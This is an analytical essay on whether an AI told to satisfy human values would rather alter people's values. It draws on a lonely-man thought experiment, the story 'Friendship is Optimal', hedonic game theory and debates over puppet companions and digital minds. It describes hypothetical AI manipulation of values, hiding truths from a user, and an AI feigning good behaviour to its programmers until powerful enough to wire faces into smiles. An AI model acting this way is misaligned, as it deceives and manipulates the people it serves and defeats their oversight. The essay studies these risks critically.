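# Would an optimising AI change what people value instead of giving them what they want?

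## The question and a story that poses it

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the aims that people intend for it. One aim that sounds safe almost by definition is to satisfy human values, meaning the things people care about for their own sake. But an AI could do this in two ways. It could change people's lives so that they get more of what they care about, or it could change their values so that they care about whatever is easy to provide. According to one argument, changing the values would often be more efficient for a capable AI, especially if it plans far ahead. Whether the argument works depends on exactly what the AI's instructions reward and what else the AI could do with the same resources.

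### Four ways to help a lonely man

A man of sixty has moved to a town where he knows nobody. He wants a few friends who will walk with him at weekends, listen to his stories and notice when he stays at home. An AI with ample resources and a good understanding of human psychology has the job of satisfying that want. It has roughly four options.

It can find people in the town who would get on with him and arrange for them to meet, perhaps by steering them into the same street or the same walking club. This is *grouping*, which means satisfying social wants by arranging which real people live, work or spend time together. It can instead make him a friend who is a *created mind*, a new being with experiences and values of its own. It can also give him a *puppet character*, a friend with no mind, whose every word and gesture the AI produces. Or it can change the man himself, until he no longer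 minds an empty house or until he enjoys television as much as he would have enjoyed company.

Changing the man in this way is *value manipulation* if the method bypasses his reasoning, or if he would reject the method if he understood it. These conditions matter because people change each other's values all the time, usually without complaint. If a neighbour lends him records until he loves jazz, the neighbour has changed what he cares about, but the change came through his own listening and judgement, and he probably wouldn't object if he learned what the neighbour was doing. A drug in his tea that removes his wish for company would bypass his reasoning. Many cases fall between these two, and it is far from obvious where a designer should draw the line.

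Values also differ from *preferences*, the more specific wants that follow from values and circumstances. The man values companionship and prefers to walk on Saturdays. If an AI tells him that the walking club meets on Sundays, his preference will probably change while his values stay the same, and the AI will not have manipulated him.

The AI in this example is an *optimiser*, an agent that picks whichever available action scores highest on its *objective*, its rule for scoring outcomes. If changing the man scores even slightly higher than finding him friends, the optimiser changes him, without malice. An *influence incentive* is a feature of an objective that lets an agent score higher by changing people.

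The instruction "satisfy human values" doesn't specify whether the AI's objective has an influence incentive. Suppose the AI removes the man's wish for company and he then spends ten contented years alone. A *current-values objective* scores each moment by the values people hold at that moment, including values the optimiser has changed, so the ten years are a success. An *original-values objective* scores every moment by the values people held before the optimiser acted, so the same years are a failure, because the man wanted friends when he moved to the town and never made any. Both are fair readings of the instruction, and an engineer could write down either one without noticing the choice.

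### The efficiency argument

The following argument for expecting manipulation uses the term *horizon* for how far into the future the optimiser counts results.

1. Real people's wants conflict, so any arrangement that brings the man together with real neighbours leaves some of his wants, or some of theirs, unmet.
2. Created minds cost resources for as long as they exist, and they bring wants of their own, which an AI that satisfies values must then satisfy too.
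3. One change to a mind can pay off for as long as that mind lasts.
4. The optimiser has a long horizon.

Conclusion: the optimiser will prefer changing the man's values to finding or making him friends.

Set out like this, the argument does not account for puppet characters. A puppet has no wants that could conflict with the man's, and it presumably takes fewer resources to run than a whole mind, so neither of the first two premises counts against it. The argument needs another premise. It may be enough that producing a puppet's conversation still takes some resources every year. Or the man may care whether his friend is real. A puppet then satisfies him only in the sense that he believes he has a friend, and an objective that scores what he values rather than what he believes will give the puppet little credit.

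The appeal to a long horizon also needs more care than it usually seems to invite. Let the change to the man cost *C*, paid once, and let it yield satisfaction *m* in every later year. Let the best alternative yield *a* each year and cost *k* each year to keep up, with everything in the same units. Over a horizon of *T* years the change scores *mT* − *C*, and the alternative scores (*a* − *k*)*T*. The change comes out ahead when

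*T* × (*m* − *a* + *k*) > *C*.

If the bracket is positive, some horizon is long enough to favour the change, however large the one-off loss from making it. If the bracket is zero or negative, no horizon is long enough, and when it is negative, a longer horizon gives the optimiser more reason to leave the man as he is. A longer horizon therefore favours manipulation only by multiplying a yearly advantage that already exists, which makes the one-off loss matter less by comparison.

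The yearly advantage would come partly from *k*, the upkeep that any friends require, but mostly from *m*, which depends on the AI's objective. Under a current-values objective, the AI can push *m* close to the maximum because it gets to choose what will satisfy the man. Under an original-values objective, making him content with solitude leaves *m* near zero. The four premises don't specify which objective the AI has, yet the conclusion reverses depending on the answer. Anyone who makes this argument is assuming, knowingly or not, that the AI will get credit for satisfying values that it installed.

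The individual premises are also less secure than they look. Real people's wants conflict, but they also fit together. The widow two doors down may be hoping for a visitor, in which case one introduction satisfies two people. A created mind brings wants, but if the objective counts that mind's satisfaction, easily met wants would add to the score. And a change to a mind may not last. A man who stops missing company still has his character, his memories and his grown-up children on the telephone, any of which might make him miss it again, and if the AI has to repeat the treatment every spring, the effort is no longer one-off. These objections don't refute the argument, but they do mean that "often more efficient" is a claim about particular numbers in particular cases, which nobody can settle just by noting that minds last a long time.

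### Friendship is Optimal

The best-known story about an AI with this job is "Friendship is Optimal", published in late 2012 by a writer using the name Iceman. It is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. According to its page on TV Tropes, a reader-written wiki of storytelling devices, Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and safety.

In the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game from a studio run by Hanna, one of the world's leading AI experts. The studio had to shut down an AI she built for an earlier game after it began to show signs of wanting to take over the world. For the new game, she builds an AI version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia (CelestAI for short), and gives it a single drive, to "satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies".

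CelestAI's drive extends well beyond the game. It invents a way to upload human minds, which copies them into a computer but destroys the original body. Uploaded people wake as ponies in Equestria, the game's world, and do not age. Over the following decades nearly everyone emigrates. After the last human on Earth dies, CelestAI starts turning the planet into computing hardware, then moves on to other stars and galaxies. It spares an alien species that happens to fit its programmed definition of a human, and treats anything outside that definition as raw material.

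Inside Equestria people live in *shards*, worlds that CelestAI builds around one person or a few. It designs each shard and its inhabitants for the benefit of the humans in it, and even chooses the ratio of the sexes. The shard of David, a lonely young man, has about twenty mares to every stallion. David's old friend James runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard from time to time. So CelestAI does bring some real people together, but it creates most of the companions that people have in Equestria, such as Butterscotch, the pony David falls in love with.

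"Puppeting" could describe two different things CelestAI does in the story. It operates the figures around a person, speaking the lines of a shopkeeper or a sweetheart who has no mind. It also steers the person, as when it tries to persuade David to upload by playing on his failures at dating, with a cynical lecture about which men women go for. Unlike those figures, David has a mind and makes his own decision, but he bases it on material that CelestAI picked for its effect. According to TV Tropes, the game's points and badges also steer people, who like to watch a number go up and will do a good deal to keep it rising.

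An AI could do either of these things without the other. It might surround the lonely man with puppet characters and leave his values unchanged, or it might talk him out of wanting friends without staging any characters. The moral complaints also differ. The complaint about the staged friend is that the man lacks something he thinks he has, while the complaint about the steering is that he has lost something he used to want, or at least that somebody else decided he should lose it.

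CelestAI is close to an ideal case for the efficiency argument. It understands exactly how the human brain operates and knows each uploaded mind completely, so changing what someone values would take little effort. Its subjects do not age, so the benefits of a change could last for an extraordinarily long time. Even with galaxies of resources, CelestAI has a reason to use less hardware on each person's companions, because an optimiser has no point at which it has done enough, and the hardware it saves could satisfy somebody else.

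But CelestAI mostly serves people's values as it finds them, or at least stays closer to them than the argument would predict. Uploading does change the mind in some ways. New arrivals know how to move a pony's body and make the right social gestures, and they find ponies attractive. Elsewhere CelestAI changes the world instead of the mind. Equestria's ponies are vegetarian, so it grows plants that taste of meat for people who would miss it. David has to learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because he values learning that way. CelestAI holds back because, in the story, it may alter a mind further only with that person's consent, as it does for a reluctant executive called Lars. Without the consent rule, it is much less clear why CelestAI would grow meat-flavoured plants.

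The story gives a worked case, detailed enough for readers to ask whether each kindness in it had an easier substitute. It cannot show that any of this is likely, and Iceman has since argued in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that no existing AI looks anything like CelestAI.

### Smiles

The worry that an AI might alter people to get its reward is older than the story. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines whose primary emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then build what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reward the more intelligent machines and unhappiness would punish them.

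The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's proposal and the dispute that followed in *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky had claimed that Hibbard's AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied, somewhat indignantly, that by the time people could build superintelligence, they could also build recognition more accurate than any human's, and that molecular pictures would not fool it.

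Yudkowsky replies that examples alone don't determine what a machine learns. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which allows 2^65,536 different images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting those images into smiles and everything else. An enormous number of these sortings will fit any training set that engineers could collect. Pictures of human smiles, frowns, cats and boats don't establish whether a molecular smiley-face belongs with the smiles. People feel sure that it doesn't because they draw on everything else they care about, which the training pictures don't contain.

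This argument proves less than Yudkowsky's tone suggests. As he says himself, if the examples leave the matter open, the AI's own way of generalising decides it. The number of possible sortings is no reason to expect a sophisticated learner to generalise in this foolish way, so Hibbard may have been right about the molecular faces.

Hibbard has more trouble with a scenario near the end of the essay, in which the AI has learned exactly which facial expressions he would call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the expression really is one that Hibbard's detector should accept. A commenter on the essay thought that even early on, the AI would please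 its programmers mainly to keep them from suspecting anything, since the few smiles they could give it are trivial beside the number it could manufacture later. Here again, the AI's long horizon means that a distant payoff determines what it does today.

In 2004 Hibbard amended the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this would merely lead the AI to mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

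Scoring satisfaction itself instead of its outward signs could answer his objection, but it would not resolve the lonely man's case. An AI that measured the lonely man's satisfaction directly and without error could still change him so that an evening alone satisfied him completely. Under a current-values objective, the resulting high score would not be an error.

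## What grouping real people can and cannot deliver

The simplest way to help the lonely man is to introduce him to people he would like, but they must also like him and prefer his company to their other options. Economists and computer scientists have studied such matching problems for decades. Their results show that there is a limit to what even a perfect matchmaker could achieve, although the limit is often higher in a large town than in a small one.

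### Ann, Ben and Cat

In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Greenberg and Dreze (1980) studied situations in which people act in groups and care which group they belong to. Their work led to the *hedonic game*, a model in which each player ranks all the groups they could belong to. Players care only about who else is in their group, not about how people outside it are grouped. An outcome is a *partition*, which puts every player in exactly one group, possibly alone.

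A set of people *blocks* a partition if all of them would rather leave their present groups and form a new one together. The *core* consists of the partitions that no set of people blocks. If the core is empty, every partition has some set of people who would rather leave their groups and form their own.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat each want company on a weekend walk. Ann would most like to walk with Ben, Ben with Cat, and Cat with Ann. Suppose also that each scores a walk with their first choice at 3, a walk with the other person at 2, a walk with all three at 1 and staying at home at 0. If everybody could have their first choice, the total would be 9. But there are only five ways to divide three people into groups, and the highest total any of them gives is 5, when two people walk together and the third stays at home.

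| Partition | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total | Who would rather leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann with Ben, Cat alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Ben and Cat |
| Ben with Cat, Ann alone | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Cat and Ann |
| Cat with Ann, Ben alone | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Ann and Ben |
| All three together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Any two of them |
| Everyone alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any two, or all three |

Ann is walking with Ben, but Ben prefers Cat, and Cat prefers Ben to staying at home, so Ben and Cat go off together. Ann is now alone, and Cat prefers her to Ben, so Cat leaves Ben for Ann. Ann then leaves Cat for Ben in the same way, which brings them back to where they started. No grouping is stable, so the core is empty. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives almost the same example, except that its players would rather be alone than in a group of three.

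No arrangement lasts if people are free to move. This might not matter to an optimiser that maximises only the total, since it could house Ben and Cat at opposite ends of the town and still score 5. But more intelligence wouldn't raise that score, because there are only five possible partitions and none scores higher than 5.

### When people settle

The example would prove little if all preferences behaved like this, or if hardly any did. Woeginger describes a simple case, due to Farrell and Scotchmer, in which a stable partition always exists. In this case, the members of any group agree about how good it is, so one scale ranks all the groups. Members of the best group cannot do better elsewhere, so none of them will join a breakaway. Setting that group aside and repeating the choice among the remaining people until nobody is left produces a stable partition.

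*Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) gives two other conditions that guarantee a stable partition. Both also require groups that their own members rank at or near the top. Some natural assumptions are not enough. A stable partition may not exist when people care only about the size of their group, or in *additive* games, where each person gives every other person a number and values a group at the sum of its members' numbers.

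Mutual liking makes groups more stable, but it doesn't always stop people from leaving together. Suppose that in an additive game, Ann's number for Ben equals Ben's number for Ann, and the same holds for every other pair. If one person gains two points by moving to another group, everyone else's combined total also rises by two points. So in the partition with the highest total, nobody can gain by moving alone. This result goes back to *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002). The core can still be empty, meaning that in every partition, some set of people would all gain by forming their own group.

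It also matters how people feel about the other members of their group. *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players* (2011) studies players who judge a group by a single member. It reports that Cechlárová and Romero-Medina proved that if players judge a group by its best-liked member and have no ties in their rankings, a stable partition always exists and a fast procedure finds it. Ann, Ben and Cat could then walk together. Each would have their favourite there, and if they didn't mind the third person, the total would be 9. If players judge a group by its worst-liked member instead, the core can be empty. So the trouble in the example comes from the circle of first choices combined with a third person spoiling the walk.

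### Searching a large town

There are five ways to divide three people into groups, 115,975 ways to divide ten, and about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty. An AI grouping a whole town could not check every possible division, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could find a shortcut that always works.

Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most believe no such method exists. According to Woeginger, Ballester proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a stable partition exists when each player lists the groups they would accept rather than be alone.

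Ballester's proof starts from an old puzzle that is known to be hard, the puzzle of whether a set of people can be divided into trios from a list of allowed ones. Ballester gives each person two companions and arranges the preferences so that these three chase each other in a circle, as Ann, Ben and Cat do, unless the original person gets into an allowed trio. A stable partition then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for stability would also solve the puzzle quickly.

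Additive games are harder still. Even a correct guess at a stable partition is hard to verify, because one has to rule out every group that might break away, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional person. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a stable partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it among the hardest problems with this two-layered structure of guessing and checking. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) extended the result to games in which liking is mutual and most people are indifferent to most others, which seems closer to a real town. Finding a stable partition in such games will probably take exponentially many calls to a program that can itself solve NP-hard problems.

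Stable groups can be hard to find even when they are guaranteed to exist. Woeginger compares two cases from Dimitrov and colleagues in which each person counts everyone else as a friend or an enemy. In the first, people want as many friends in their group as possible, and care about having fewer enemies only when the number of friends is equal. A stable partition is easy to find by putting two people together whenever a chain of friendships leads from each to the other. In the second, people want above all to avoid enemies. A stable partition always exists in this case too, but it must contain the largest set of people who are all friends with one another, and finding that set is NP-hard.

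An optimiser might ignore stability and look only for the partition with the highest total. Finding that partition is also NP-hard, even in some games where a stable partition is easy to find.

These results would probably do little to stop a powerful optimiser. They concern exact answers in the worst case, so a method could still do well on nearly all real towns. The optimiser does not need to prove that its partition is the best. It could start from people's existing friendships, move one person at a time whenever the move raises the total, and stop when no such move is left. The result might fall short of the best partition and still be far better than what people manage by chance.

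Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast approximation method can always come close to the size of the largest set of mutual friends in a network. But this is also a worst-case limit, and an AI that failed to find the largest circle of friends in a town would presumably still find some good ones.

So the choice between grouping people and altering them seems to depend less on how much computing is needed than on the most that grouping can achieve. Grouping cannot give Ann, Ben and Cat 4 of the points, but an optimiser might gain those points by making companions or by changing what the three of them want.

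### Status, trade and persuasion

The players in hedonic games don't care what happens in other groups, but real people often do, so these games leave out an important kind of want. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for things whose value to one person depends on how much other people have. Status is the clearest example, since one person has more of it only if somebody else has less. If ten members of a walking club all want to lead it, an AI can satisfy only one of them. If they care about their rank, the AI can't raise one member without lowering another, because the ranks from 1 to 10 always add up to 55.

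Some people expect competing for status to become people's main activity once *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do, has made material goods plentiful. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against this, partly on the grounds that people will upgrade their minds and lose interest in such games. A commenter disagrees, writing that even if 99% of people find something better to do, few other pursuits can absorb unlimited wealth. If that is right, an optimiser could spend a great deal on people's status without raising the total.

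Grouping can ease the shortage a little. Another commenter on the post points out that people already join niche hobby communities to feel special, and ignore all the other hobbies. Splitting a hundred people into ten clubs creates ten top places instead of one. This works only for people who care about their standing inside the club, since being the best bell-ringer in town does very little for someone who wants to be the most admired person there.

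Good company may also reduce the demand for status. One commenter suspects that a fixation on status usually comes from insecurity, and that a parent absorbed in looking after a family may find status much less interesting. If so, an AI that found people real friends would satisfy their desire for friendship and also weaken their desire for status, without needing to tamper with either. This is a guess about psychology, and another commenter predicts that a significant fraction of people will always find a way to feel insecure.

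*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that serious conflicts of values are limited, because people's wants mostly concern how their own lives go, the universe is large, and negotiation and trade can produce good compromises between people who still disagree. This is persuasive for land, money and hobbies, but less so for companionship, since Ann's wish is entirely about her own life and yet nobody can grant it without involving Ben.

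Trade doesn't make any grouping in this example stable either. Suppose, generously, that the three could transfer satisfaction to one another point for point, so that Ann could compensate Ben for what he loses by walking with her. Any two of them can produce 5 points together, so no two will settle for less than 5 between them. Across the three pairs that adds up to 15, which counts each person twice, so the three need at least 7.5 points in total. The best partition produces only 5, so however they share it, some pair could do better by leaving. They could agree to a binding rota in which each pair walks together one week in three. Each person would then average 1⅔ points a week, which is fairer and would last as long as they kept their word, but the weekly total would still be 5.

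The remaining option is to change the wants themselves, which people constantly do to each other. Someone who would hate an AI that persuaded everyone to adopt more compatible values may be quite happy for people to try it, and may even think they ought to, because helping a friend enjoy things that don't require anyone else to lose does the friend a favour. It can seem inconsistent to praise people for doing this but forbid an AI to do it.

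There are fairly good reasons for the distinction, though. A friend who argues with Ann can lose the argument. Her other friends will tell her different things, and whoever persuades her usually has to live with the result. An AI talking to everybody at once, with one aim and far greater skill, would face none of these checks. But the checks matter more than whether the persuader is human, and they don't always hold between people. A charismatic bully can bypass a friend's reasoning, and an AI could in principle offer an honest argument and accept a refusal. The view that people may rightly persuade one another is best understood as a view about methods and power, which usually happens to favour human persuaders.

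### What real company has in its favour

In the example, very little persuasion would be enough. Suppose that after a few awkward outings Ann, Ben and Cat come to enjoy walking as a three, and each now scores it 2 instead of 1. The total rises to 6, which is more than any pairing can give. The arrangement is also stable, so the core is no longer empty. Ann would still rather walk with Ben alone, but Ben would get 2 from that, the same as he gets now, so he has no reason to leave.

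Nobody needs to plan this change. People who spend time together learn each other's stories, drop some habits and get used to others, through their own experience and choices. An AI can introduce them and leave the rest to them. But an optimiser could get the same extra point with a drug, so a designer who wants it to prefer the slow route has to give it a reason to.

Another advantage of grouping real people is that the AI doesn't have to create new minds. The neighbours already exist and look after themselves, so the AI needs few resources after introducing them.

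People may also value their neighbours as friends partly because those neighbours have wants of their own. The essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* (January 2009) argues that sympathy with other minds makes human relationships one of the most complex parts of human life. People smile when someone they love smiles, and wince when that person winces. If this sympathy is a large part of what people value in company, an AI that removed every conflict between friends would also remove some of what they value in the friendship. It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument, because many people would gladly do without the conflicts.

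How well the AI can do also depends on the size of the population. Suppose it finds three more people in the next town, with the same tastes as Ann, Ben and Cat. Nobody minds whether they walk with an original or a double, but nobody wants to walk with their own double, and larger groups still score 1. The AI can now pair Ann with Ben, Ben's double with Cat, and Cat's double with Ann's double. In each pair one person scores 3 and the other 2, so the total is 15 of a possible 18, compared with 5 of 9 before.

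This partition is also stable. Ben would like to leave Ann for a Cat, but one Cat already has her first choice, and the other would only swap one Ben for another. The same holds for everyone else who has their second choice. Most of the loss in the original example came from the person left at home, and with six people nobody has to be left out.

More variety could close the remaining gap, but more copies of the same three people would not, because every pair would still contain one person with their second choice. Suppose that any given stranger has one chance in a thousand, independently of the others, of being an excellent match for the lonely man, with the liking mutual. Among a hundred strangers he has about a 10% chance of finding at least one such match, and among five thousand he has more than 99%. The calculation leaves out the possibility that his best match prefers a rival, but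 a larger town also contains more people whom that rival might prefer.

An AI could make good use of a large population because it could know far more people than any human matchmaker and notice pairs who would otherwise never meet. Distance matters less if it can also help one of them move. The lonely man's first reasonable complaint might be that nobody in his town shares his sense of humour, and a good search can find people elsewhere who do.

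How much the remaining shortfall matters depends on how people judge what they have. Most people look for the best partner or friend they think they can get, rather than the best possible one, and stop searching when they find somebody good enough. If Ann is like this, a walk with Cat may satisfy her completely, in which case scoring it at 2 out of 3 overstates what she is missing. But having more choice can also raise people's expectations of what they should be able to get, making them less content with matches that are no worse than before. If an AI searched the whole world for friends for the lonely man, he might therefore be more content if it didn't show him the full list of candidates.

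## Creating companions, with and without minds

If an AI can't find the right people for Ann, Ben and Cat, it could create a companion for each of them who is free every weekend, likes the same walks and never prefers anyone else. Ann, Ben and Cat could then each score 3, for a total of 9, which no grouping of the three can reach. The companions could be puppet characters or created minds.

### A companion for each

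Suppose, in the same invented units as before, that running a puppet subtracts 0.5 from the score each period. Running a created mind subtracts 1, because the optimiser has to run the whole mind and not only the parts Ann can see and hear. Three puppets then give a net score of 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. Three created minds give 9 − 3 = 6 if the objective counts only Ann, Ben and Cat. If it also counts the new minds, and each of them also scores 3, the net score is 18 − 3 = 15.

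The optimiser can use different methods for different people. Ann can walk with Ben, which scores 3 for Ann and 2 for Ben, while Cat gets a created companion, which scores 3 minus 1 for creating it. The total is 7 even if the companion's own satisfaction isn't counted, which is higher than the total for creating three minds. This arrangement is also stable, which no arrangement of the three people alone could be. Ben would still rather walk with Cat, but Cat has no reason to leave her companion because it is as good as her first choice.

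Created companions also offer less advantage in a larger population. When the three people had doubles in the next town, grouping scored 15 for six people, or 2.5 each, with no upkeep. A puppet also gives each person 2.5 after upkeep, and a created mind that isn't counted gives 2. So the optimiser gains most from creating companions where there are few people to choose from, or for someone whose wants few others share.

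### Believing in a friend and having one

A puppet can do a lot for Ann, such as remembering her stories, noticing that she is limping and making her laugh. But if she also wants another mind to know her and enjoy her company, the puppet can only give her the appearance of this, because it has no mind.

An objective that scores what Ann believes would still give the puppet 3 as long as she wrongly believes it has a mind, but one that scores what is true must give it less. Suppose that two of her three points depend on her companion having a mind, and that Ben and Cat feel the same way.

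| Arrangement | Score by what people believe | Score by what is true |
|---|---|---|
| Two walk together, one stays at home | 5 | 5 |
| Three puppets | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Two walk together, one has a puppet | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Three created minds, not counted | 6 | 6 |
| Two walk together, one has a created mind, not counted | 7 | 7 |
| Three created minds, counted | 15 | 15 |

People don't have to care very much about reality for the ranking to change. A puppet has an advantage of only 0.5 points over a created mind, so three created minds score higher than three puppets if each person loses more than half a point when their companion has no mind.

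An objective that measures belief also gives the optimiser a reason to control what Ann finds out. She loses two points on the day she discovers the truth, so the optimiser does better if it keeps her away from a neighbour who might tell her. This would keep her ignorant without changing her values. The optimiser could instead tell her at the start, and the puppet would then score whatever she gets from a companion she knows has no mind. That may be quite a lot for some people, and studies of AI companions have begun to test how much.

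However, the optimiser behind the puppet knows Ann extremely well, so if it has a mind, perhaps somebody does know Ann after all. In "Friendship is Optimal", according to TV Tropes, CelestAI insists when pressed that her friendship is no less real for serving a purpose. But the optimiser isn't the friend Ann thinks she has, and if Ben and Cat have puppets too, all three are spending their weekends with the same optimiser.

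*Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky's essay about sympathy between minds, argues mainly against puppets as romantic partners. It responds to a one-line utopia from a chat channel, in which everyone lives in a volcano lair with "catgirls", his joking name for partners without minds. Yudkowsky grants that this would be more fun than many serious proposals for the future. But he objects that romance is about the most complicated thing people do, because two minds respond to each other, and a partner with no mind turns it into a game for one player. He fears that giving up that part of life would make human existence much simpler and poorer. He also imagines men and women retreating to their ideal partners and having nothing more to do with each other.

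One commenter on the essay replies that a well-designed partner needn't be simple. The best chess player might find games against a computer more interesting than games against people, even though nobody inside the computer is trying to win. This is a fair reply about interest and difficulty, but it doesn't help someone who wants to be loved back. Another commenter asks whether a mindless partner is worse than none for people who would otherwise be alone. Yudkowsky's argument seems weakest here, because a lonely man of sixty has no complicated friendships for a mindless partner to replace, although a good enough one might stop him from ever looking for them.

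The essay also describes a friend who told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years with such partners. When Yudkowsky said the friend would get bored, the friend replied that he would modify his brain to prevent it. He dropped the idea within a couple of years. The exchange suggests how a puppet could lead to a change in values. A simple companion becomes dull over time, so the optimiser must either use more resources to make it interesting or change the person so that it takes less to interest them.

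Yudkowsky bets that a few psychological nudges to unhappy couples, to behaviour or to desire, could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population. So he would rather change people's wants slightly than leave those wants unchanged and satisfy them with puppets. Anyone who thinks that every change of values is worse than every substitute has to disagree with him. In the example, the small change that led Ann, Ben and Cat to enjoy walking as a group of three brought the total to 6 with no upkeep. Three created minds achieve the same total when only the people count. The essay doesn't describe the nudges in enough detail to show whether they would count as manipulation.

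### Whether a puppet could have a mind by accident

The figure of 0.5 is based on the assumption that a convincing puppet takes less computing than a mind. This is plausible for a shopkeeper who sells Ann bread and remarks on the weather. A friend who walks with her for thirty years has to stay in character, surprise her now and then, and answer when she asks what he was afraid of as a boy. The optimiser might produce this behaviour without creating a mind, as an actor can play a grieving widower without grieving. But the most reliable way to work out what a particular person would say may be to run something very like that person.

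In "Nonperson Predicates", Yudkowsky raises this problem for any AI that tries to predict people. Such an AI will look for the most accurate models it can find. An accurate model of a man who says he has experiences will reproduce that claim, for much the same reasons that he makes it. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently detailed model is probably a person in its own right. An AI that tests many hypotheses about somebody could therefore create a great many people and end each one when its prediction fails.

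His worry is about prediction, so it applies to more than puppets. To choose which neighbour to introduce to Ann, an optimiser might first simulate a year of walks with each candidate. If the simulations were detailed enough, it would have created and discarded hundreds of people before introducing her to anyone. The same could happen if it tested changes to Ann's values on copies of her. So a designer can't prevent the AI from creating minds just by telling it not to make companions.

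Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns 0 only when a computation is not a person. It must return 1 for every person, and it may also return 1 for computations that are not people. The test requires only enough of a theory of consciousness to recognise some clear cases where consciousness is absent. The entry *Nonperson predicate* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, notes that a test that returned 0 only for rocks would satisfy the definition. To be useful, a test must also return 0 for programs complicated enough to build a capable AI from. Yudkowsky says he has no such test.

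Butnaru, a forum commenter, points out that if someone runs a program to ask whether it feels conscious, and the answer is yes, the test has already created the mind it was supposed to prevent. So the test has to examine the program without running it, which limits what anyone can learn. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and a perfect detector of minds may be impossible for a similar reason. But a nonperson predicate doesn't have to be perfect. It is easy to prove that some simple programs stop, and it may similarly be possible to clear some simple puppets and refuse to run the rest. However, the cleared puppets may be too simple to fool Ann for thirty years.

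The optimiser's search makes mistaken approvals more likely. *Nonperson predicate* warns that the pressure to model humans accurately may tend to steer the search towards flaws in the test. If more lifelike puppets score higher, the optimiser will look for the most lifelike puppet the test allows. The test is most likely to be wrong about puppets like that, so the one Ann loves best may be one it should have rejected.

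### Counting the new minds

Suppose instead that the optimiser creates minds deliberately and its objective counts them. Each new mind adds 3 points, less a deduction of 1. If Ann, Ben and Cat each have company worth 3, the net score with *n* new minds is 9 + 2*n*, which is 15 for three minds and 2,009 for a thousand. The three people need only three companions, but the optimiser has no reason to stop there, because each extra mind raises the score by 2. If it makes a thousand, the other 997 can keep each other company or be minds that don't want company.

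The second possibility takes fewer resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They give many reasons to think that digital minds could qualify. Software is quick to copy, and a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person, so it could live many subjective years in one calendar year. It needs no housing or medicine, and its designers could leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

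The most efficient minds might also want very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include a mind that prefers that at least fourteen stars exist, and another that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. Suppose such a mind uses only 0.01 units of resources and still scores 3. With 100 units, the optimiser could keep 100 companions like Ann's, for a net gain of 200, or 10,000 button minds, for a net gain of 29,900. On some theories of well-being, satisfying such odd preferences would not count as a benefit. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could also give digital minds close equivalents of friendship, love and achievement in virtual reality, using few resources. They suggest that loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past could make these friendships deeper than any between humans.

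Shulman and Bostrom note that making existing humans much happier by altering them may be harder than making happy minds from scratch. Brain surgery and drugs may be expensive, at least in the near term, and a radical change could destroy the person's identity or something else of value. If the objective counts new minds, the optimiser could therefore create minds with easily satisfied values instead of changing people to have them. Ann could still be at risk. Her house and food use resources that could run a great many button minds, so an optimiser that merely adds up scores could raise the total by taking them.

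*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post, argues that the paper's discussion of super-beneficiaries conflates the claim that a single digital mind could gain more than a human from the same resources with the claim that a large number of them could jointly gain more. The distinction may affect how strong anyone's moral claim is, but it makes no difference to an optimiser that maximises total benefit. The post also argues that a mind that never tires of one pleasure has no reason to move on to others. If a good life needs a balance of different goods, that mind might do worse than a human. An objective that scored such a balance would reduce the advantage of button minds, but the optimiser could still multiply minds with more rounded lives.

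Whether it would be a mistake to create many companions with minds is a question in population ethics. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, views on which it is good to add happy people to the world probably favour creating these minds. On other views, the answer depends on whether creating them benefits beings who exist anyway. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* discusses principles that would give human interests a much lower priority, and takes no position on whether to accept that result or reject the principles. An engineer who tells an AI to "satisfy everyone's values" takes a position on these questions, probably without meaning to.

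Scoring the average instead of the total only partly helps. When two of the three walk together and the third stays at home, the average is 1⅔. If we ignore costs, every new mind that scores 3 raises that average, even if nothing improves for Ann, Ben or Cat.

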